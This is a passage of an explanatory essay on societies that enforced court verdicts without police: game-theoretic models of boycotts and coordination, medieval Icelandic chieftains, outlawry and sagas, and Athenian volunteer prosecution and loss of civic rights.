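# Historical legal orders enforced by private parties without a central police

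## How rules can be enforced without police

Several earlier societies had courts but no officials to carry out their judgments by force. A court in medieval Iceland could sentence a man to outlawry, which meant that anyone could legally harm him and nobody was allowed to help him. The person he had wronged, or that person's family, had to carry out the sentence. Classical Athens had no professional police force or public prosecutor, and nearly every step of a lawsuit depended on private initiative. Lanni (2016), in *Law and Order in Ancient Athens*, nevertheless describes the city as remarkably peaceful, by today's standards as well as ancient ones. Some economists similarly claim that medieval merchants kept one another honest by refusing to deal with cheats.

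In all of these accounts, a court or similar body declares a man guilty, and other people punish him even though it is nobody's job. This is puzzling because the punishers have something to lose. A farmer who goes after an outlaw may get hurt, and a merchant who boycotts a cheat gives up any profit from trading with him.

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people need a central power to keep them in awe. Most social scientists since have agreed, allowing exceptions mainly for small groups or groups whose members are much alike. Federica Carugati, Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast argue on OUPblog that Athens does not fit these exceptions, since it had about 250,000 inhabitants and serious conflict between rich and poor.

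### Four terms

A *public classification* is a judgment or record, open to the whole community, of whether an act or a person has broken its rules, such as a jury's verdict or a list of defaulting debtors on a church door. A *private sanction* is a penalty imposed by people who hold no enforcement office, such as a boycott, a seizure of goods or a killing that the law permits. *Community enforcement* means that community members punish a wrongdoer who did not wrong them personally. *Public force* is coercion by officials acting for a ruler, city or state.

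Private sanctions, community enforcement and public force can overlap. A creditor who takes his debtor's cow on his own account imposes a private sanction. If the neighbours then refuse to lend to the debtor, their refusal is both a private sanction and community enforcement. If a bailiff takes the cow, that is public force. Public force may also play a part when no bailiff appears, since the debtor may hand over the cow quietly only because he knows a bailiff would come if he resisted.

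### Repeated dealing and its limits

The standard starting point for analyzing trade without enforcement is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each of two people does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were honest. Suppose two merchants ship goods to each other sight unseen, with payoffs invented for illustration. If both send sound goods, each gains 3. If only one sends sound goods and the other sends rubbish, the cheat gains 5 and his victim loses 1. If both send rubbish, neither gains anything. Cheating therefore earns a merchant 5 instead of 3 if his partner is honest, and saves him from losing 1 if his partner cheats. So both cheat and gain nothing, when each could have gained 3.

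Repeated trade can change this. Suppose the two merchants trade every season, and each stops dealing with the other for good once cheated. Cheating now brings 2 more than honesty, but the cheat loses 3 in every later season. Whether that deters him depends on his *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 for how much the next dealing is worth compared with the present one. It is low if he is impatient or if there may be no next dealing, because he is about to move away or his partner is old. With a discount factor of 0.9, next season's 3 is worth 2.7 to him today, the season after that 2.43, and the whole lost future 27, which is more than the 2 he gains. With a discount factor of 0.2, the lost future is worth only 0.75, so he cheats. The gain and the loss are equal at a discount factor of 0.4.

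Two merchants with a high discount factor therefore need no court. But a weaver who buys from a particular dealer once in ten years has little future trade to withhold if the dealer cheats him. That dealer may still sell to somebody in the weaver's town every week, so he has a lot to lose if the whole town would refuse to trade with him. Community enforcement thus turns many occasional dealings into something like one long relationship.

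It also requires much more of people. Bystanders have to find out that the dealer cheated. A formal model of merchant judges by Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Weingast addresses that difficulty. Its key result, according to Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* (2025), is that no trader has to know every other trader's full history. Bystanders must also agree that what the dealer did was cheating, which is often what is in dispute. Even those who know the facts and agree about them may hesitate, because a punishment that works when many people join in can be a waste of money for someone who tries it alone.

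### Why private punishers need a verdict

An invented example illustrates this last difficulty. A dealer sells wool by weight to two weavers, Ada and Bruno. He gains 6 by wetting the wool he sells to one of them, and loses 4 for each weaver who boycotts him the next season. The prospect of one boycott does not deter him, because he would still come out 2 ahead, but the prospect of two does, because he would end up 2 behind.

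Boycotting the dealer costs a weaver 1, because other dealers charge more. If both weavers boycott him, he learns that cheating is unprofitable and deals honestly from then on, which is worth 2 to each weaver. If only one does, he keeps cheating.

| | Bruno boycotts | Bruno keeps buying |
|---|---|---|
| Ada boycotts | Ada gains 1, Bruno gains 1 | Ada loses 1, Bruno gains 0 |
| Ada keeps buying | Ada gains 0, Bruno loses 1 | Ada gains 0, Bruno gains 0 |

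Suppose the dealer has just cheated Ada. Bruno would like an honest dealer. If he expects Ada to boycott, he should boycott too, since he then gains 1. If he expects her to complain but keep buying, he should keep buying too, since a lone boycott loses him 1. Ada is in the same position. Both boycotting and neither boycotting are therefore stable outcomes, meaning that neither weaver can do better by changing course alone. Both prefer the joint boycott, but they can easily get stuck without it. If Bruno thinks Ada will boycott with probability *p*, his own boycott is worth 2*p* − 1 to him on average, so he expects to gain from it only if he thinks she is more likely than not to join. Her decision depends in turn on how likely she thinks he is to boycott.

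Now suppose that the town's elders hear Ada's complaint in the market square and declare the dealer in breach, and that weavers in this town usually shun a dealer whom the elders have condemned. Bruno, standing in the square, hears the verdict, sees that Ada hears it too, and sees that she has noticed him. Each of them now has good reason to expect the other to boycott the dealer. Game theorists call this shared awareness *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Private letters from the elders to the two weavers would give them the same information but be less effective, because Bruno could not be sure that Ada's letter had arrived.

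The verdict does not change any of the numbers in the table. Nobody will fine Bruno for buying the dealer's wool, and the outcome in which nobody boycotts is as stable as it was before. A verdict coordinates people only if they already expect one another to act on verdicts. In a town where weavers have always ignored the elders, each weaver will correctly expect the others to ignore this verdict too.

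The example also makes community enforcement look easier because it has only two weavers, who can simply talk the matter over. That is harder for two hundred, and a larger group also makes free riding possible. Suppose there is a third weaver, Clara, and two boycotts are still enough. If Ada and Bruno boycott, Clara can keep buying cheap wool and also benefit from the dealer's later honesty, so she gets 2 while they each get 1. She will be tempted to do this whatever the elders announce, so something else has to persuade her to join the boycott, such as the prospect that the others will shun her too.

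### Hadfield and Weingast's account

Hadfield and Weingast (2012), in *What is Law?*, claim that a shared institution that classifies conduct as wrongful or not can sustain order through decentralized punishment alone, even if it has no power to punish. In their model, one seller deals repeatedly with two buyers, and, as with the wool dealer, only a joint boycott deters him. Each buyer has a private view of what counts as a breach, which neither the other buyer nor the seller can observe. If the buyers boycotted whenever one of them complained, the seller could not predict the complaints, so the threat would not influence his conduct. The buyers therefore need one public classification of what counts as a breach. A buyer will accept a classification that sometimes differs from her own view as long as it condemns the conduct she objects to often enough to make the boycotts worthwhile for her,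 including those she joins on the other buyer's behalf.

Once the seller has cheated, however, a boycott cannot undo the damage, and a buyer would lose less by continuing to buy. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) argues that she boycotts anyway because the others are watching. If she doesn't, the other buyer and the seller both conclude that the common rules are no longer worth her while. The other buyer then stops boycotting too, and the seller can cheat them both as he pleases. She therefore boycotts today to preserve the belief that another boycott would follow the next breach. Hadfield and Weingast derive several requirements for the classifying institution from this reasoning. Its rulings must be public, clear and reasonably stable, a neutral party must have the last word on doubtful cases, and a buyer with an unusual grievance must be able to present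 her evidence. The rules must also serve everyone whose help the punishment requires, but they need not serve anyone else. If the boycott works without the peasants, the model allows the rules to ignore wrongs done to them.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *What is Law?*, a short summary of the 2012 paper, rightly calls the argument an existence proof. It shows that such an order is possible in principle but does not predict where one will arise. The proof also relies on a strong assumption, as Clara's case shows. Both buyers are indispensable, so neither can leave the work to the other, and each can see at once whether the other has done her part. In a port full of merchants, some will be dispensable and many will be out of the others' sight.

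*Law without the State* (Hadfield and Weingast 2013) applies the model to medieval Iceland, California during the gold rush, and the medieval merchants of Europe and the Muslim Mediterranean. With Carugati, Hadfield and Weingast also applied it to Athens, where ordinary citizens helped to make the rules, judge the cases and enforce the penalties. They argue that this wide participation gave Athenians both common knowledge of the rules and a reason to uphold them. On OUPblog, the three warn that private enforcement can slide into social violence, a greater danger now that people have automatic weapons and car bombs than when they had spears and clubs.

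*Law without the State* reinterprets existing case studies, so its conclusions can be no more reliable than those histories. If merchants did not boycott cheats, or if a prince's officers were collecting the debts, the model may still be logically sound, but the case would not support it.

### What to ask of each case

Deciding whether a past society worked in the way the model describes means answering some fairly plain questions about it.

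- Who classified the conduct? It might be a judge, a jury of citizens or an assembly, or there might be only gossip. It matters whether the community ended up with one answer or with several rival ones, since people who follow different verdicts will not punish together.
- How did the verdict become known? The people who were supposed to punish had to hear of it, and they needed grounds for thinking that others had heard of it too. An announcement at a yearly assembly does this much better than letters that take months to cross the sea.
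- Who punished, and why did they bother? A victim may want revenge or his money back, and that needs little explanation. A bystander needs some other motive. One possibility is easy to overlook: a merchant who turns away a known thief may only be looking after his own purse, in which case he would do the same whatever he expected other merchants to do, and nobody has to coordinate anything.
- How much public force stood behind the private punishers? This is often the hardest to establish from the surviving records, because a threat that works seldom has to be carried out. A document may show a creditor taking his debtor's goods, or a merchant paying up after his colleagues complained, and leave out the official whom both men knew they could call.

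## Medieval Iceland, where the winner of a lawsuit carried out the verdict

Norwegians began to settle Iceland around 870, many of them, according to medieval tradition, to get away from King Harald Finehair. The island had no native population and was too remote to invade easily, so the settlers could organize themselves much as they liked, and they did without a king. During the period historians call the Commonwealth, or the Free State, which lasted from about 930 until Icelanders accepted Norwegian rule in 1262–64, they had laws, a national assembly and several levels of courts. They had no police and no executive, and Hall (2018), in *Not becoming a state*, remarks that there was nobody to "call".

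### Chieftains, followers and courts

An Icelandic chieftain, or *goði* (plural *goðar*), helped make law, named judges and supported his followers in their disputes. His chieftaincy was private property, which he could sell, share, give away or leave to an heir. Every farmer had to follow a goði, but he could choose which one and change chieftains without moving house, so neighbours often followed rivals. Gogłoza (2018), in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*, describes the limits on this choice. From about 965 the country had four quarters, and a goði needed special permission to take a follower from another quarter. Servants and labourers could not choose at all, since they counted as followers of their master's goði.

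Each May, three goðar held a local assembly, and each named twelve farmers as judges. Cases that the local court could not decide, and cases between men from different local assemblies, went to the Althing, the national assembly that met for two weeks every June. Kerekes and Williamson describe its courts in *Discovering Law* (2012). The holders of the thirty-six oldest chieftaincies each named four farmers, who drew lots for places on four quarter courts. Each quarter court had thirty-six judges, and thirty-one had to agree on a verdict. Since each of these goðar had on average one judge on each court, a litigant with the judges of six goðar on his side could block a verdict against him. From about 1005, a Fifth Court took the deadlocked cases. The goðar named forty-eight judges to it, the litigants struck out twelve, and a simple majority of the rest decided.

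The goðar also sat together at the Althing as a law council, which amended old laws and made new ones. The only national official was the lawspeaker, who served for three years and recited a third of the laws each summer but could not enforce them. A new law lapsed if he left it out of the recital, under a rule that Canadian Mysteries' *Laws of Early Iceland, Grágás* reproduces in translation. A goði who arrived late at the Althing without a good reason paid a fine and forfeited his chieftaincy.

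News of a verdict could travel quickly. A goði could require one in nine of his better-off farmers to ride with him to the Althing, and the rest paid a levy to cover the travellers' costs. Pedersen (1999) notes that the levy fell on heads of household between sixteen and eighty whose wealth exceeded a certain level. Gogłoza cites a medieval count of 4,560 farmers with full rights early in the twelfth century, so the goðar could call on about 500 of them to make the journey. Each August a goði could hold a meeting at home to report what had happened. People there also saw which of his followers had stood by him in that summer's disputes and which had deserted him.

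### A lawsuit from summons to confiscation

Suppose a farmer killed his neighbour in a quarrel over grazing. He had to announce the killing promptly at a nearby farm, because a man who concealed a killing was guilty of murder, a much more shameful crime. The dead man's closest male relative then decided whether to prosecute.

If he did, he summoned the killer in front of witnesses and stated the offence and the penalty he wanted. He also called a panel of neighbours, usually nine for a killing, who would declare at the trial what had happened. At the Althing he announced his suit in public and presented his witnesses and panel to the quarter court. The killer could object that a panel member was too closely related to the prosecutor, or that the prosecutor had got the prescribed wording wrong, and the case could fail over such a mistake. The judges then gave their verdict.

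Minor offences brought a fine, and serious ones brought outlawry, which had two degrees. A *lesser outlaw* had to leave Iceland for three years or become a full outlaw. Anyone could legally attack a *full outlaw* for the rest of his life, and anyone who gave him food, shelter or passage out of the country risked lesser outlawry. Outlaws of both degrees also lost their property. Many killers avoided these penalties by agreeing on compensation with the victim's family, which they could do at almost any stage.

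Two weeks after the assembly, the prosecutor went to the outlaw's farm for the confiscation court, where a goði presided. The court paid the outlaw's creditors and set aside his wife's property. The goði then took a fee, and the prosecutor shared the remainder with the men of the district. Because the court met on the outlaw's land, the prosecutor had to bring enough men to hold it safely. If the outlaw had fled, the prosecutor also had to find him.

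Sometimes a man punished a wrong before any court had ruled on it. Miller (2024), in *Grágás and the Legal Culture of Commonwealth Iceland*, discusses *vígt*, the right to kill or to avenge a wrong with impunity. If the dead man's family sued, the court then decided whether the killer had been within his rights.

A poor farmer could hardly manage such a prosecution alone, but he could transfer his claim to a stronger man. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an injury entitles the farmer to 100 ounces of silver. He has one chance in ten of collecting it, and trying would cost him 5 ounces, so the claim is worth 5 to him (a tenth of 100, minus 5). A goði with fifty men has four chances in five of collecting, at a cost of 20, so the claim is worth 60 to him. Any price between 5 and 60 leaves both better off, and the offender now faces fifty men. How much the victim gets depends on how many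 strong men want the claim. If only one lives nearby, the farmer may get little more than 5. The offender still stands to pay 100, so the threat of a lawsuit can deter him even when the victim gains almost nothing.

### Hrafnkel's lawsuit

*Hrafnkels saga*, a thirteenth-century prose tale about events in the tenth, follows a dispute through nearly all of these steps. Hrafnkel, a goði in eastern Iceland, has sworn to kill anyone who rides his favourite stallion without permission. His shepherd Einar rides it, and Hrafnkel kills him. Hrafnkel then offers Einar's father, a poor man named Thorbjorn, generous support for the rest of his life. Thorbjorn refuses because he wants arbitrators to judge between them as equals, a demand Hrafnkel finds insulting.

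Thorbjorn transfers the claim to his nephew Sam, who knows the law, and Sam summons Hrafnkel to the Althing. There he and Thorbjorn ask one chieftain after another for support. All decline, because Hrafnkel has done them no harm and has humiliated everyone who ever took him to court. Sam finally wins over two brothers from the far side of the country, one of them a goði with a large following. At the trial, their men pack the space around the court so tightly that Hrafnkel cannot get near enough to defend himself. The judges sentence him to full outlawry.

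Hrafnkel rides home and carries on as before until Sam and the two brothers arrive with an armed company, catch him in bed, string him up by the heels and hold the confiscation court. Sam spares his life and takes over his farm and his chieftaincy. Some years later Hrafnkel, who has grown rich again elsewhere, kills Sam's brother and drives Sam out. Sam rides across the country to ask his old allies for help, but they refuse because they are tired of making the journey.

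### What the sagas and law books can prove

*Hrafnkels saga* dates from about three centuries after its supposed events, and many scholars regard the plot as largely fiction. According to Scheel's edited volume, *Narrating Law and Laws of Narration in Medieval Scandinavia*, such stories are indispensable for understanding legal culture, but their depictions of law also serve other purposes, such as criticising injustice. A saga is therefore evidence of how a thirteenth-century audience thought a lawsuit might go, but not of how often lawsuits went that way. The sagas about the thirteenth century were written much closer to the events, but they describe the years when the Commonwealth was collapsing.

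The law books are not straightforward records either. Icelanders kept their law in memory until 1117, when the Althing decided to have it written down. The collection known as Grágás survives mainly in two manuscripts from the thirteenth century. In *Law and Fiction in Medieval Iceland*, McSweeney (2014) argues that the makers of these manuscripts, working after the king of Norway had taken over, chose and arranged older legal material to make the Commonwealth look like a time of freedom and equality, as a criticism of the new order. In *Fiction in the Code* (2018), McSweeney suggests that one of the manuscripts, Konungsbók, may have been more an elegy for a world its maker thought he had lost than a guide to the law in force.

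McSweeney's argument concerns selection, so the individual rules may still be old. Miller (2024) finds that laws and sagas often explain each other, so the procedure was probably real. Their agreement is weaker evidence about society, because people of the same century and similar rank wrote both. Archaeology provides independent evidence that some Icelanders were far richer than others from early on. Gogłoza reports that a typical Viking-period longhouse had 40 to 80 square metres of floor, while the largest had 276.

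### Friedman's case for private enforcement

David Friedman's *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* (1979) made Iceland famous among economists. He asked whether a society could leave all enforcement of its law, even the law on killing, to private people. Two objections seem obvious: poor victims would get no justice, and powerful offenders would ignore the verdict.

Friedman's answer to the problem of the poor victim was that claims could be transferred. He argued that defiance became more expensive for powerful offenders the longer it lasted. An outlaw who resisted needed men to fight for him, and every injury they inflicted gave somebody a new claim. Those men also became liable, so an offender who could have afforded the original compensation might be unable to afford the resistance. Friedman also thought that competition restrained the goðar, or chieftains, because a farmer could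 leave a useless one for another. Kerekes and Williamson argue further that a goði whose rulings offended local ideas of justice lost followers, so competition helped Icelanders find out which rules suited them, much as a market helps people find out which goods are worth making.

To judge how violent the system was, Friedman looked at the Commonwealth's last decades, which Icelanders themselves considered intolerable. He used a figure of about 350 violent deaths between 1208 and 1260, recorded soon after they happened. In a population of about 70,000, that is roughly seven deaths a year, or ten per 100,000 people, close to the American rate of murder and manslaughter when he was writing. He reasoned that if the worst period was no more violent than the United States of the 1970s, the earlier centuries must have been fairly peaceful.

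The count is probably too low. Saga writers cared about the feuds and battles of prominent families, and would have had little reason to mention a labourer who died in a brawl or a vagrant whom farmers killed lawfully. Differences in medicine, however, make Iceland look more violent by comparison, since many wounds that killed a medieval Icelander would not kill an American near a hospital. The American rate has also fallen by about half since Friedman wrote. Even an accurate count would not show how much of the peace was due to the law. Farms stood about a kilometre apart on average, and people who live that far from one another have fewer chances to fight.

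### Feud, settlement and the power of chieftains

The legal historian William Ian Miller, by contrast, treats vengeance, lawsuits and peacemaking as parts of a single process of feud in *Bloodtaking and Peacemaking* (1990). In this process, people tried to keep honour and injuries balanced between the two sides. A man with a grievance could sue, kill or offer to settle, and he often did more than one. Winning in court put him in a better position to bargain or take revenge, but the dispute might continue for years.

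Gogłoza notes that most disputes ended in private mediation or arbitration. *Egils saga* shows how superior force could influence a settlement. A farmer named Steinar lets his cattle graze on land belonging to Thorstein, the son of the old warrior and poet Egil, and Thorstein kills two slaves sent to herd them. Steinar summons Thorstein and demands lesser outlawry for each slave. According to the passage in Canadian Mysteries' *Law in "Egil's Saga"*, this was the penalty for killing another man's slaves unless the killer paid compensation before the third sunrise, and two sentences of lesser outlawry counted as full outlawry. Steinar has a strong case, but Egil rides up to the assembly with eighty armed men. Steinar's father, an old friend of Egil's, proposes that Egil settle the matter on any terms he likes. Egil awards nothing for the slaves and orders Steinar to leave his own farm, and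 the court never gives a verdict.

Canadian Mysteries attributes the saga to Snorri Sturluson, a descendant of Egil, and dates it to about 1220–1240. Snorri was one of the most powerful chieftains of his day and knew what armed men could do to a court, so the scene is better evidence for his century than for Egil's.

Historians disagree about how easily a farmer could leave such a chieftain. By the twelfth century many farmers were tenants, and some rented their livestock as well as their land. A tenant whose landlord was also his goði risked losing his home if he switched to another. Orri Vésteinsson, whose work Gogłoza reports, estimates that the number of leased farms rose to 2,500 in the twelfth century and considers the tenants "not politically free in anything but the most technical sense". Jón Viðar Sigurðsson puts tenants at no more than a quarter of all farmers even in the thirteenth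 century and thinks they were fairly independent. On either view, the goðar had more reason to please wealthy farmers, about a tenth of the total, than the rest.

The 4,560 farmers with full rights were a minority in a population of about 60,000, though that total includes their wives and children. It also includes labourers, who had to contract for a place in a household each May and mostly worked for food and lodging. An able-bodied person without a household could become a full outlaw, and a farmer who castrated or even killed him might face no penalty. Slavery lasted until about the middle of the eleventh century, and debt bondage lasted as long as the Commonwealth did. These people had little share in whatever protection competition gave farmers. Hadfield and Weingast's model allows for such neglect of people whose help nobody needs.

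### What a verdict changed

In Hadfield and Weingast's account, a verdict is useful because it brings bystanders together against a wrongdoer. In Hrafnkel's case, the verdict seems instead to have given the stronger side permission to act. Dozens of chieftains were at the Althing when the court outlawed him, but only the two brothers who had already agreed to help Sam took action. When they later lost interest, Hrafnkel took everything back. If verdicts had mobilised the whole community, Sam would not have needed to find a patron first.

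However, bystanders can affect the outcome without joining the attack. Suppose an outlaw has ten men in his household and thirty friends, and his opponent can raise twenty-five men. Before the verdict, the opponent would face forty men. After it, any friend who takes the outlaw in or defends him commits an offence and may lose his own farm. If twenty-five of the thirty friends stay at home, the opponent faces only fifteen men and can win without gaining any new supporters.

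Refusing an outlaw shelter was also much easier than hunting him down. Because helping an outlaw was an offence, a cautious farmer had a selfish reason to refuse and was less tempted to leave the work to others. A man who prosecuted a helper could hope for a share of the helper's goods. But someone still had to bring and enforce that second lawsuit, and he needed armed support just as in the first.

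A scene in *Gísla saga*, whose hero lives for years as an outlaw, supports this account of verdicts. Gísli's brother Thorkel gives him goods and promises to warn him of danger, but will not take him in because he does not want to be prosecuted himself. Others shelter Gísli, some at great risk. Grettir, another famous outlaw, survives for almost twenty years in his saga. These two are exceptional, since sagas were seldom written about outlaws who died in their first winter, but their stories show that the ban on helping an outlaw was far from fully effective.

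Most likely, a verdict coordinated bystanders in a limited way, by giving the loser's friends a reason to stay out of the fight. That was enough only when the two sides were fairly evenly matched. A goði with many hundreds of men could protect anyone who helped him, and no ordinary farmer would dare to prosecute the goði's friends.

### Living standards under private enforcement

Even if private enforcement kept the peace, it might have left people poorer than a government would have. Geloso and Leeson (2020), in *Are Anarcho-Capitalists Insane?*, test this by comparing body height, wages and population growth in Iceland with those in parts of medieval Europe that had rulers. They exclude modern states because Icelanders could not have chosen a kind of government that did not exist in the Middle Ages.

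Height is a rough measure of childhood nutrition. Average heights estimated from skeletons are about 172 centimetres for two early Icelandic samples and 175.2 for one from the twelfth to the sixteenth century. English averages range from 167 to 171.8 and Norwegian ones from 170 to 173.3, while the Swedes were mostly taller, at 172.8 to 176. Geloso and Leeson conclude that Icelanders were certainly not notably shorter than other northern Europeans, but warn that the samples are tiny and that nobody knows the social rank of the dead. The tallest Icelandic sample has six skeletons, and some of those people may have grown up under Norwegian rule, which covers more than two centuries of the sample's period.

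To compare wages in Iceland and England, Geloso and Leeson start with Friedman's estimate that an Icelandic woman making woollen cloth around 1200 earned 28.8 grams of silver a year. They raise this to 36 grams because later research suggests that clothmakers worked faster than Friedman assumed. They then multiply by 1.33, the ratio of men's to women's pay in England, and get about 48 grams for an Icelandic man. An English farm worker in the 1260s earned about 311 grams, more than six times as much, but prices were much higher in England. Geloso and Leeson therefore calculate how much of six goods each wage would buy, then deduct the payments that English peasants owed their lords, which they put at between a quarter and a half of farm output.

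| What a man's yearly wage would buy | England, before dues | England, after dues | Iceland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef (lb) | 996 | 498–747 | 739 |
| Wool (lb) | 111 | 56–83 | 142 |
| Butter (lb) | 269 | 135–202 | 106 |
| Cheese (lb) | 520 | 260–390 | 106 |
| Tallow (lb) | 220 | 110–165 | 106 |
| Dried fish (number) | 320 | 160–240 | 319 |

Before the deduction for dues, the English worker could buy clearly more of four goods and about as much fish, while the Icelander could buy more only of wool. After it, by Geloso and Leeson's calculation, the Icelander could buy more beef, wool and fish, and the Englishman more butter, cheese and tallow. The result therefore depends heavily on the deduction, which is open to question. Peasants paid the dues out of what they grew on their own holdings, and a hired worker would not necessarily have paid a lord a quarter or more of his wage. The calculation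 also leaves out the rent that many Icelanders paid.

The beef figure is even less reliable. Geloso and Leeson assume that an Icelandic cow yielded 750 pounds of meat, as a cow did in nineteenth-century Canada, but they admit that this may be too much. If a cow yielded half that, the Icelandic wage would buy about 370 pounds of beef, less than the English wage would buy even after the heaviest dues. They note that their price for a cow may also be too high, which would partly offset the lower yield.

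Geloso and Leeson use population estimates of 30,000 Icelanders in 925 and 70,000 in 1100, an increase by a factor of 2.33. The population of the British Isles grew by a factor of 2.5 between 800 and 1100, and those of France and Germany grew more slowly. Rapid growth is unsurprising on a newly settled island, although Geloso and Leeson argue that good land was already scarce. Between 1100 and 1200 Iceland's population did not grow, while that of the British Isles rose by 40 percent. Geloso and Leeson attribute Iceland's stagnation to its distance from Europe's expanding trade, and perhaps to emigration.

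The figures make it hard to claim that Iceland was strikingly poor by medieval standards, but they are too rough to show that it was as well off as England. They are also weak evidence of how well enforcement worked, since climate, soil and distance from markets could easily have outweighed any difference that courts and chieftains made.

### How the Commonwealth ended

In the early Commonwealth many chieftains had retinues of ten or twenty men. By the thirteenth century, according to Hall, five families controlled the country and could each raise 700 or 800 men. The civil wars that followed are known as the Sturlung age, after Snorri's family, the Sturlungs. Pitched battles, almost unknown until then, became a regular part of politics, and about a hundred men died at Haugsnes in 1246. Rival leaders went to King Hákon of Norway for support and became his men, and between 1262 and 1264 the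 Icelanders accepted him as their king.

Kerekes and Williamson blame the legal system's failure on the church tithe, a compulsory tax that Iceland introduced in 1097, rather than on flaws in the system itself. A quarter of the tithe went to the poor, and much of the rest went to the owner of the local church, who was often a goði. He could therefore grow rich without keeping his followers satisfied, and use the money to acquire more chieftaincies. Gogłoza adds that the tax was regressive, with lower rates for larger fortunes, which would have helped widen the gap between rich families and everyone else.

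This explanation fits the timing poorly, because more than a century passed between the tithe and the worst of the wars. A slow accumulation of property could account for the delay. The tithe may have paid for the takeover, but two rules of the system that Friedman and his followers admire made it possible. A goði could buy, inherit or be given another chieftaincy, and from the later tenth century the law fixed the number of chieftaincies. A discontented farmer could only move to one of the existing chieftaincies in his quarter, whereas customers in an ordinary market who dislike every seller may attract a new one. Each quarter at first had nine goðar with judicial powers, or twelve in the north. If one family acquired all the chieftaincies in a quarter, a farmer there could not escape that family by changing chieftains.

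Hall offers another explanation as a set of hypotheses in an outline. He suggests that the settlers deliberately set up courts and chieftaincies that kept power dispersed, and that feuding and its settlement made enough peace for people to manage without a state. Around 1200, organisation around powerful individuals and their dependants began to dominate instead. This explains the long period without a ruler better than it explains the change, since Hall does not explain why the new kind of organisation prevailed when it did. A possible reason is that chieftaincies were fixed in number and could be bought.

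Norwegian pressure clearly affected how the Commonwealth ended. The king's offers of titles and backing gave ambitious chieftains a reason to fight on and gave other Icelanders a way to stop the fighting. Norwegian pressure is less convincing as the original cause, because the rival leaders who sought the king's help already commanded large forces. The king's first law code for Iceland, Járnsíða, took power from the goðar (Bodleian Libraries, *Legal history*). Another code, Jónsbók, replaced it in 1281.

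Some of the old institutions survived under the king. Groups of at least twenty farms, called *hreppar*, had looked after the local poor independently of the goðar, and there were still 162 of them in 1703.

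## Classical Athens, where volunteers prosecuted and juries decided

Athens in the fifth and fourth centuries BCE had far more government than medieval Iceland. An assembly open to all adult male citizens made the decisions, and a Council of 500 prepared its business. *On the Benefits and Costs of Legal Expertise* (Fleck and Hanssen 2011) reports that between 700 and 1,100 officials held office at any one time. Most were ordinary citizens chosen by lottery for one-year terms. But the city had no professional judges, public prosecutors or police force, so it relied on private citizens to bring most wrongdoers to court and sometimes to punish them. Historians disagree about how much of this work private citizens did and how much they left to officials.

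### Private suits, public suits and volunteer prosecutors

Only the victim could bring a *private suit*, which concerned a wrong to a particular person, such as an unpaid debt. Homicide was also a private matter, so the dead person's relatives prosecuted. Any citizen who wished could bring a *public suit* over a wrong to the community, such as treason or bribery. Historians call him a volunteer prosecutor, because no official had a duty to act. Some conduct, such as a beating, allowed either kind of suit. The victim could sue for assault and keep the damages, or anyone could prosecute the attacker for outrage, with a fine going to the city.

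A case began when the accuser summoned his opponent to appear before a magistrate. The magistrate clarified the issue in dispute and arranged a trial, and he rarely refused to let a case proceed. The jurors were citizens over thirty who had sworn to judge by the laws, and they drew lots for places in each day's courts. A few hundred of them heard a private suit, and sometimes more than a thousand heard a public one.

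Both litigants had to speak for themselves, although they could recite a speech that a professional had written. They also had to find the relevant laws and bring copies, which a clerk read aloud. No judge told the jurors what the laws meant. The jurors voted without discussing the case, and the trial was over within a day. If the law did not fix a penalty, each side proposed one and the jurors voted again to choose between them.

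Some public suits paid a successful prosecutor part of the money that the city recovered, but many paid nothing. A prosecutor who won less than a fifth of the votes owed the city 1,000 drachmas and lost the right to bring such a case again. On a jury of 501, he needed 251 votes to win and 101 to avoid these penalties. Jurors earned half a drachma a day, which Fleck and Hanssen put at half a skilled worker's wage in the mid-fifth century and about a quarter by the late fourth. By that measure, the fine equaled 500 to 1,000 days of skilled work.

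This penalty discouraged blackmailers, who threatened rich men with baseless prosecutions. It must also have discouraged honest citizens with a doubtful case, since they risked a large sum for a benefit that the whole city would share. Personal hatred led some people to prosecute anyway. In *Against Nicostratus* (Demosthenes, trans. A. T. Murray, 1939), the speaker has reported two slaves as the property of a man in debt to the city, so that the city can confiscate them. He tells the jurors that he wants revenge. To show that he is not after money, he gives up his reward and points out that he is risking 1,000 drachmas over slaves worth 250.

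### How the winner of a private suit collected

A plaintiff who won a private suit had to collect the money himself. If the loser missed the payment deadline, the winner could go to his house or land and seize property. He might bring friends, and he had to know what the loser owned and where he kept it. Officials may sometimes have helped. Edward Harris notes in *Who Enforced the Law in Classical Athens?* that a debtor in Aristophanes' comedy *Clouds* seems to expect the headman of his district to collect what he owes to private lenders.

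If the loser drove the winner away, the winner could bring a second suit, for wrongful resistance. If the loser lost again, he still owed his opponent the debt and also owed the city an equal sum. Suppose the original debt is 600 drachmas. By resisting, the loser saves 600 if his opponent gives up or fails in court, but pays 1,200 if his opponent sues again and wins. Looking only at the money, he should resist if he thinks his opponent has less than an even chance of suing again and winning. A poor winner with few witnesses might well have less than an even chance, so the penalty gave less protection to people who could not manage a second trial.

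A private debtor risked more than money, because the second verdict made him a debtor of the city, which had officials and a prison. In Iceland, according to Friedman, a man who resisted a verdict instead made more private enemies.

### Atimia, the loss of civic rights

A man who owed money to the city suffered *atimia*, the loss of civic rights, until he paid. Some crimes led to atimia for life. A man with atimia could not speak in the assembly, sit on a jury, hold office, bring a lawsuit or enter the marketplace and the temples. Unlike an Icelandic outlaw, he could usually stay in the city, and nobody was allowed to kill him. But since he could not sue, a neighbour who cheated him had less to fear.

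Atimia was a public status that any citizen could help enforce. The city kept lists of its debtors, and anyone who saw a debtor in a place forbidden to him could denounce him to a magistrate. Harris recounts the case of Pyrrhus, who came from an old aristocratic family and served as a juror while he owed money to the treasury. Somebody denounced him, a court tried him and the city put him to death.

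This procedure needed only one denouncer, because a magistrate then took over, whereas the two weavers had to cooperate to boycott their wool dealer. The denouncer had to be confident that the magistrate would make the arrest and that the jurors would convict. People were still tempted to leave the job to somebody else, and an enemy of the debtor was the most likely to act anyway.

### A dispute over ship's equipment

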